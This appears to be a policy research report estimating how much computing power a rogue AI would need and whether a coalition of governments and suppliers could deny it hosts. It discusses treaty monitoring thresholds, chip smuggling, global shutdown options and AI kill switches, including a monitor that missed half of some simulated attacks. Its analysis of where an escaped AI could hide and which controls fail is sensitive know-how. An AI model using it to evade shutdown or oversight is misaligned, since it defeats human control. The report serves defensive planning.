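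The leading developers have trained larger models than this. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ operations, still only a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Ostrovsky adds that companies use many times as much computing power on experiments as on the final run, so a developer's chips could run more copies than one would estimate from the final run alone.

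The argument is weaker for a coalition because it describes an AI with access to its developer's chips. An AI that escaped with only its weights would leave that hardware behind, and the number of copies it could run would depend on the machines it could find. Under Karnofsky's assumption, a server with eight H100s could run at most about 80 copies, so a million copies would take at least 12,500 servers. He writes that a "relatively modest amount of property" could house a huge population of AIs. That might become true with the chips of 2036, but today a million copies would need a data centre of more than 100 megawatts.

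Karnofsky also considers a world that allows only a few human-level AIs to run. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Plenty of chips would not be running advanced AI, and one escaped AI could make a few copies of itself, earn money and have human allies rent more servers. This is a serious objection to relying on low numbers of AIs for safety. However, the growth depends on suppliers continuing to rent out servers, which a coalition would be trying to stop.

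His main scenario would be harder for a coalition to deal with. In it, companies have installed hundreds of millions of AIs throughout the economy before the AIs turn against people. These AIs would not have to escape or find hardware, and shutting them down would mean losing the services they provided.

### A scenario with a million rogue copies

AI 2027 is a widely read fictional forecast of how AI might develop. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is a variant in which a developer releases the weights of a capable model in mid-2026 and people set copies loose, giving many of the copies money to get started. About 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026. A stronger stolen model then replaces most of them, and the population reaches about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

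The numbers come from a story, so they should not count as evidence. November 2026 has passed without any report of such a population. Even the attack on Hugging Face involved only about 700 agents.

The scenario still helps estimate what such a population would cost. At $54 an hour for a server with eight B300s running 64 agents, each agent costs 84 cents an hour. A million agents would need 125,000 chips and cost $7.4 billion a year. Somebody would have to earn or steal that much every year and find suppliers willing to take the money.

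AIs that run separately would need far more hardware than AIs that share servers. Sixty-four agents can share a server because they all use one set of weights in its memory, but a separate AI needs its own copy. At K3's size, 100,000 AIs would need 12,500 B300s if they shared servers this way, and 800,000 if each had its own server. A large population of separate AIs would therefore have to consist mostly of much smaller and less capable models.

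A high count would also exaggerate the danger if the AIs had different goals. Ånestrand imagines that 70 per cent of the first 100,000 mainly earn money, 20 per cent conduct cyberwarfare for states and 7 per cent have miscellaneous aims. Only 3 per cent, or 3,000 AIs, set out to cause destruction. Even in this pessimistic story, the rogue AIs of 2026 have too little computing power to do significant research on improving themselves.

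### Whether more computing power means more harm

Some important results take very little computing power. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no users.

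The work took 60 hours on Anthropic's machines and cost about $100,000 in usage fees. At Spheron's prices, $100,000 would rent a server with eight B300s for 77 days. If an equally capable model could run on that server at a similar cost, it could finish the same work in that time. Anthropic's price probably includes a profit, which would shorten the time, but its model may be too large for one server. An AI short of chips could still solve a problem like this, but more slowly.

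GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox were cheaper still, at about $1,000 each, or the price of 19 hours on such a server.

More agents do little for a project whose steps have to follow one another. Engineers describe the limit with Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Here *s* is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence, and *n* is the number of agents. If a tenth of a project is sequential, the 64 agents on one server finish it 8.8 times as fast as one agent would. A million agents finish it 10 times as fast, so the other 15,600 servers add very little. A large population could try many more approaches, which helps if nobody knows which one will work. But copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, so they may repeat each other's failures.

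Work that consists of many independent jobs, by contrast, speeds up in proportion to the number of servers. To write a personal message of 750 words to each of 100 million people, an AI would need about 18 months on one server of Spheron's kind, less than six days on a hundred, and 80 minutes on 10,000. Elections and financial panics can be over long before a single server has finished. A single server could also be too slow to keep up with many defenders repairing their systems at once.

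Other tasks depend on physical labour, which an AI can direct but cannot replace with computing power. Building a factory takes workers or robots, and materials and equipment limit how fast laboratory experiments can go. In Ånestrand's scenario, even a terrorist group with several copies of a very capable AI needs months for its laboratory work.

A large population of agents can approach more people and keep up more relationships, so it will find more who are willing to help. But when many people receive similar approaches, they also notice and warn each other. Persuading one official may achieve more than writing to a million strangers, because an AI depends on other people's authority.

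The harm a rogue AI can do depends on computing power far more for some kinds of action than for others. Making a single discovery depends mostly on how capable the AI is, while running something the size of a government department depends mostly on how many copies there are. A coalition that limited a rogue AI to one server would prevent most of the harm that requires many copies, but it would have little protection against a harmful discovery if the AI was capable enough.

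### One server, a small data centre and a large one

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the latest estimate of the world's AI computing power, 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. A B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a server with eight B300s counts as about 18. The table below uses Spheron's figure of 64 agents per server and a power draw of 10 kilowatts per server.

| | One server | Small data centre | Large data centre |
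|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Power before cooling | 10 kW | 1 MW | 100 MW |
| Agents at 32 tokens a second | 64 | 6,400 | 640,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 18 | 1,800 | 180,000 |
| Share of the world total | 0.00009% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| What it could support | One or a few research problems, finding weaknesses in software, a small online business, advising a group of human helpers | Dozens of such projects at once, thousands of simultaneous conversations, the office work of a large company | Conversations with millions of people a day, the office work of a government, research in competition with AI companies |

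The last row is a judgement, and it holds only if the model is capable enough for the task. A hundred servers running a weak model would not discover what one server running a brilliant model might. Each level also requires that the agents can reach the outside world and that somebody acts on what they write.

The shares in the table are already too high, because companies keep installing chips. The world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At that pace, it would have passed 40 million H100-equivalents by December 2026, and each share would be about half as large.

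The large data centre would make up a smaller share of the world's AI capacity by electricity than by computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, and 100 megawatts is a third of one per cent of that. The share is lower partly because new chips do more work per watt than most chips in service, and partly because the 100 megawatts excludes cooling.

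Few sites have 180,000 H100-equivalents, but the largest have many more. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.475 million and could run roughly 5 million agents at the same efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese data centre with 170 megawatts but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, because its Huawei chips do less computing per watt. A rogue AI hosted there could run fewer than half as many agents as the table gives for 100 megawatts.

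The choice of model also affects how much work a medium-sized site can do. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips, using about 23 megawatts, could process 6.9 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, or 24 trillion with the smaller V4 Flash. Both figures include the text the models read. An AI could do about three and a half times as much routine work by using the smaller model.

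If every chip in the world in March 2026 had been as productive as Spheron's, a rogue AI that controlled all of them could have run about 70 million agents of K3.1 Pro's size. That is less than a quarter of the population Karnofsky imagined. To run a million agents, it would have had to take around 1.5 per cent of the world's hardware from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, so the same million agents would need less than 0.5 per cent a year later.

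## How small a defecting supplier could be

Millions of households could run a small rogue AI, but only about a hundred sites in the world could run half a million copies of a large one. A shutdown coalition's odds of success depend on the number of possible hosts, how likely each host is to defect, and how soon the coalition would notice a defection.

### Who could host what

Nobody publishes a count of possible hosts. A rough estimate can start from the world's total AI computing power, which has probably passed 40 million H100-equivalents, and a guess at how it is divided among sites. Suppose half of it is in data centres with about 10,000 servers of the eight-B300 kind that can run Kimi K3. Suppose a tenth is in sites with about 100 such servers, and 1 per cent belongs to owners with just one. Each server counts as 18 H100-equivalents, so the number of single-server owners is:

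40 million × 0.01 ÷ 18 ≈ 22,000

The same calculation gives about 2,200 sites with 100 servers each and 110 with 10,000 each. The shares are guesses, so these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

Gaming cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory are far more common. If 2 per cent of the roughly 130 million people who use the gaming service Steam each month own one, that is about 2.6 million cards.

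| Host | What it could carry | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Household with a gaming card | one copy of a model with 27 to 40 billion parameters | 2 to 3 million |
| Small firm or university lab with one large server | Kimi K3, running up to 64 agents | 20,000 |
| Hosting company with 100 servers | 6,400 agents, or training a model like Kimi K3 in 300 days | 2,000 |
| Large data centre with 10,000 servers | 640,000 agents, or training such a model in about three days | 100 sites, with perhaps 20 or 30 operators |
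| State | whatever its data centres can carry, on its own power grid and network | 190, of which perhaps a dozen have a large AI data centre |

An AI that needs only one server could also rent it from a much bigger company, as one customer among thousands. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that 9 million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were available to rent. That is as much computing power as 500,000 B300 servers.

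A small firm hosting the AI still depends on its electric utility and network carrier, though neither is likely to notice one more server. A state can order utilities and carriers to keep serving the AI.

### The odds that every supplier refuses

A coalition holds only if every sufficient supplier refuses. If N suppliers are large enough and each defects independently with probability p, then:

probability that the coalition holds = (1 − p)^N

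| Sufficient suppliers | Chance that each defects | Expected defectors | Chance that the coalition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | under 0.01% |

Each of the 10,000 suppliers is ten times as reliable as each of the 100, but the coalition is far less likely to hold with 10,000 because there are a hundred times as many. To have a 90 per cent chance of holding, a coalition facing five suppliers can tolerate a 2 per cent chance that each defects. With 100 suppliers, it can tolerate about 0.1 per cent. With 22,000, the estimated number of single-server owners, it can tolerate only about one chance in 200,000, and companies probably obey no law that reliably.

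The chance that every supplier refuses also falls over time. If each supplier has a 1 per cent chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that five suppliers all refuse is 95 per cent over one year but only 61 per cent over ten. A coalition might have to last that long, because a well-kept server can run for five years or more and a disk can store the weights in the meantime.

The number of suppliers is rising too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the number of suppliers above a fixed size grows as fast, 100 suppliers large enough to sustain a rogue AI would become 250 after one year and 625 after two. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of defecting, the chance that none defects would fall from 37 per cent to 8 per cent and then to 0.2 per cent.

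### How real suppliers differ from the formula

Suppliers in the same country face the same laws and politics, so they tend to refuse or defect together. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that none of 100 suppliers would defect, and a 10 per cent chance that their government leaves the coalition, after which each has a 10 per cent chance of defecting. Each supplier's overall chance of defecting is still 1 per cent, but the coalition now has a 90 per cent chance of holding, compared with 37 per cent if the suppliers decided independently. If it fails, it faces about ten defectors at once and a government that won't stop them.

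Refusals can also make defecting more tempting, because the AI may offer more money as fewer suppliers agree to serve it. In the extreme case, the price always rises until exactly one of the 100 suppliers accepts. The average probability that a supplier defects is still 1 per cent, but the coalition always fails.

Penalties can lower that probability. Suppose a rogue AI pays twice the usual rent for a server with eight B300s, so that its supplier earns about $470,000 a year more than it would from an honest customer. To make defecting unprofitable, the penalty has to exceed $4.7 million if the coalition catches one such supplier in ten, and $47 million if it catches one in a hundred. Many small firms are worth less than $47 million, so the threat of prison would probably matter more to them than a fine. If penalties cut each supplier's chance of defecting from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent,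 there would be a 90 per cent chance that none of 100 suppliers defected.

Punishments do much less to stop suppliers that don't know whom they are serving. If each of 100 suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of hosting the AI unknowingly, on top of a 1 per cent chance of doing so on purpose, the chance that none of them hosts it drops to 0.2 per cent. Requiring hosting companies to check who their customers are could therefore help more than harsher punishment.

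The formula is too pessimistic in one respect. It counts any defection as a failure, even if the coalition ends it a week later. If T is the average time in years that the coalition takes to find and stop a defector, and p is the chance of defecting per year, then:

average number of active hosts = N × p × T

If each of 10,000 suppliers has a 0.1 per cent chance of defecting in a given year, about ten start defecting each year. If the coalition takes three months to stop each one, an average of 2.5 are active at any moment, and the AI has no host about 8 per cent of the time. If it takes a week, the AI has no host about 83 per cent of the time. The AI could survive these gaps as a file on a disk, but it would struggle to grow or finish a long project.

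### What a coalition can see

How soon a coalition finds a host depends largely on the host's size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would monitor every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that much hardware cost around $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university lab has.

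The draft includes a timetable for finding the clusters that already exist:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Registered by | Methods expected to work well inside a country |
|---|---|---|
| over 10,000 | day 1 | mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellites |
| over 1,000 | day 10 | mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| over 100 | day 100 | mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, sting operations, payments to owners |
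| over 16 | year 2 | mandatory reporting, sting operations, payments to owners, watching the black market |
| 1 | never | none |

Nobody has tried this, and the timetable assumes that governments start tracking chips before the treaty takes effect. A server that can run Kimi K3 is just over the limit, so inspectors would reach it among the last. If they needed a year to find each small host, about ten of the 10,000 suppliers in the earlier example would be actively defecting at any given time.

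MIRI set the threshold with training in mind. Running at full speed, 16 H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the treaty would allow for training a model. One critic considered the threshold too strict and suggested about 64 H100s instead. He or she calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training run so far. The higher threshold may be sensible for training, but it would leave more clusters that could host a rogue AI unmonitored. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

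MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit, which would also cover any cluster whose AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This is meant to make it harder to train a model secretly across many small sites. According to MIRI, training a frontier-scale model that way would cost nearly twice as much under the new limit and require five times as many sites.

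The memory limit is also a better rule against hosting. A site under that limit could not fit Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file in its chips' memory. But Kimi K2.6, which is about as capable as GPT-5, needs only about 640 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes and counts as eight H100-equivalents, so it could run K2.6 without exceeding either limit. Next year's models of that size will probably be more capable.

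Some strategists would go further and treat AI chips like enriched uranium, an approach they call compute security. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would use visits and cameras that reveal tampering to check that buyers still had the chips, and would supervise the disposal of old chips to prevent resale. New chips could also estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals to known points, and could switch themselves off if they left their permitted country.

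These measures would mostly reduce the number of suppliers that could each sustain a rogue AI alone, which may be easier than making each supplier more reliable. In a reply to critics, MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country joining if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This argument is more persuasive for large data centres than for a single server that a firm in a non-member country already owns.

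A state that deliberately hosted the AI would not register its chips or worry about a fine. If a dozen states could each support a large population of copies, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the coalition would have a 54 per cent chance of holding. The draft treaty allows sanctions against states that try to develop superintelligence and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. A coalition would probably need similar powers against a state that sheltered a rogue AI.

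### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

China's ban on bitcoin mining shows how hard it can be to stop people from running computers that earn money. Miners use specialised machines to process bitcoin transactions in return for new coins. The government banned mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that China's recorded share of the world's mining fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 per cent in September. In January 2022 it was 21 per cent, second only to the United States.

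The August figure of zero, which made the ban look completely successful, was probably wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance relies on location data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, and miners can conceal where they are. The Centre thinks it unlikely that anyone could have rebuilt so much capacity in a month, so many miners had probably never stopped.

The ban was still in force in late 2025, when China had 14 per cent of the world's mining and ranked third, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025).

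The Cambridge figures imply that the machines in China made about 40 × 10¹⁸ guesses a second in January 2022. If they used 50 joules per trillion guesses, which is plausible for machines of that time, they drew about 2 gigawatts, enough to power 200,000 AI servers at 10 kilowatts each.

Other miners moved abroad. The world's total mining power bottomed out in late June 2021 but had almost fully recovered by the end of the year. Kazakhstan's share was 18 per cent by August. Power cuts there in late 2021 and a week-long internet shutdown in early 2022 forced miners to suspend work, yet the country's mining power in January was only 9 per cent below its October peak. Most of the miners evidently resumed once power and internet access returned.

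The precedent is strong evidence that a government with extensive control over its power grid and internet can fail to clear out small computing sites, but it doesn't show how hard officials tried. A bitcoin mine threatens nobody's life, and local authorities may have tolerated mines that used surplus electricity. Officials would presumably search harder for a dangerous AI. But they would also have to be more thorough, because a rogue AI might need only one host to escape notice, whereas it took thousands of hidden miners to keep China's share of bitcoin mining at 14 per cent.

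### Smuggled AI chips

Despite US export restrictions, smugglers have delivered hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is for undocumented smuggling.

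An earlier estimate for 2024 alone, by the think tank CNAS (2025), ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

The median of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, but it equals nearly 37,000 servers of the size that can run Kimi K3. A rule could therefore let that many servers through while keeping 97 per cent of the computing power away from the wrong buyers, a rate that would count as a success in most fields.

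A single smuggling scheme can move a lot of hardware. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro, including a senior vice president. According to the indictment, they had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of those went on to China. At MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 900 B300 servers. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct broke its rules. If so, even a large supplier with a compliance department can unknowingly serve a forbidden customer.

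The authorities have often acted late. The charges in the Super Micro case came in March 2026, after the servers had been shipped. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports another arrest, over servers worth more than $300 million. Large shipments leave traces, but a chip can work for years before anyone investigates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in September 2026, cites public trade records in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

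Smuggling is an imperfect guide to how a shutdown coalition would fare. The Chinese government had not agreed to keep these chips out, whereas a coalition that included China could search for them both where they are exported and where they arrive. The buyers also mostly wanted to build ordinary AI products. Someone who would break an export rule for money might refuse to help an AI that threatened people, if they knew about it. The cases do show that the prospect of prison did not deter everyone, and that the buyers did not need the manufacturer's consent.

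### Shutting down electronics or the internet

If a coalition could not find every host, governments might consider measures that would affect all hosts at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures for RAND, an American research organisation. He assumed that the AI had spread worldwide and threatened an imminent catastrophe, and looked for measures the United States might take alone and at short notice.

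The most destructive method is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons exploded in space. The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire and ruin small electronic parts. But each explosion produces a field close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even within that area, a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside it to about a tenth.

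The pulse would probably do serious damage to power grids, which people need at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable. It looks even less viable against an AI that needs only one server, because 150 explosions would leave nine tenths of the world's land outside the strongest fields.

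Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it consists of about 200,000 independently run networks, which exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites and through several hundred undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange sites and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer considers it impossible to complete a physical shutdown quickly enough to be useful.

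The system that translates website names into numerical addresses may be an easier target. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the central servers went offline. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses instead of looking them up.

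Any of these shutdowns would at best contain a rogue AI, because a copy on a single machine would keep running. People would then have to search for that copy without the internet, while coping with the damage to banking, public safety and industry.

The third option is to use AI against the rogue AI. One kind of program would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer considers this option somewhat more promising but highly speculative. The defenders could run their programs on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to use whatever machines it could get. But a program independent enough to win might itself be hard to control. It also could not reach a server without a network connection.

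Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. These would do far less damage and be better suited to stopping a small host, but the coalition would first have to know where the host was.

Governments may also disagree about what they are facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. If a coalition spends its first weeks arguing about who is responsible,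 the AI has those extra weeks with its hosts.

### Containment and automatic shutdown

Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and to an AI that deliberately resists control. For accidents in which many AI agents interact too fast for people to follow, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange or shut down a nuclear reactor. Companies and governments could install them now without much political difficulty. An AI that resists would adapt to a fixed response, so he recommends that people authorise stronger measures step by step.

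He would also change the infrastructure before a crisis. Hardware in autonomous machines could require cryptographic authorisation, and energy systems could have physical controls that let people shut them down quickly. Better protected supplies of food, medicine and power would make governments more willing to order a shutdown, because it would hurt people less. These measures would make it harder for a rogue AI to act at scale, but they would do little to stop a firm from keeping a server running in its back room.

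AI companies are working on automatic shutdown for their own systems. Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that OpenAI is aiming to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases. For now, an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

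Such systems work only if their monitors detect misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, it missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the results are weak evidence of how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour. The software company MuleSoft takes a different approach, selling a kill switch that blocks the passwords and permissions an agent needs for its work.

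All of these tools depend on whoever runs the machines wanting the AI to stop. They make an escape less likely but would not help against a defecting supplier, who could leave them out.

If chips needed regular permission to work, a coalition could shut down a defecting supplier's hardware by withholding that permission, even if no inspector could enter the building. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by CNAS for chips that would stop working without a valid operating licence. Versions of this technology exist, though CNAS says they would have to become much harder to circumvent. Scher and colleagues mention a related idea for future chips, with locks that need approval from several countries.

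The chips already in use don't have such locks. Manufacturers might be able to add some controls through software updates, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install them. Sales are growing so fast that new chips would soon make up most of the world's computing power. But a rogue AI that needed only one server could still use an old one for as long as that server lasted.
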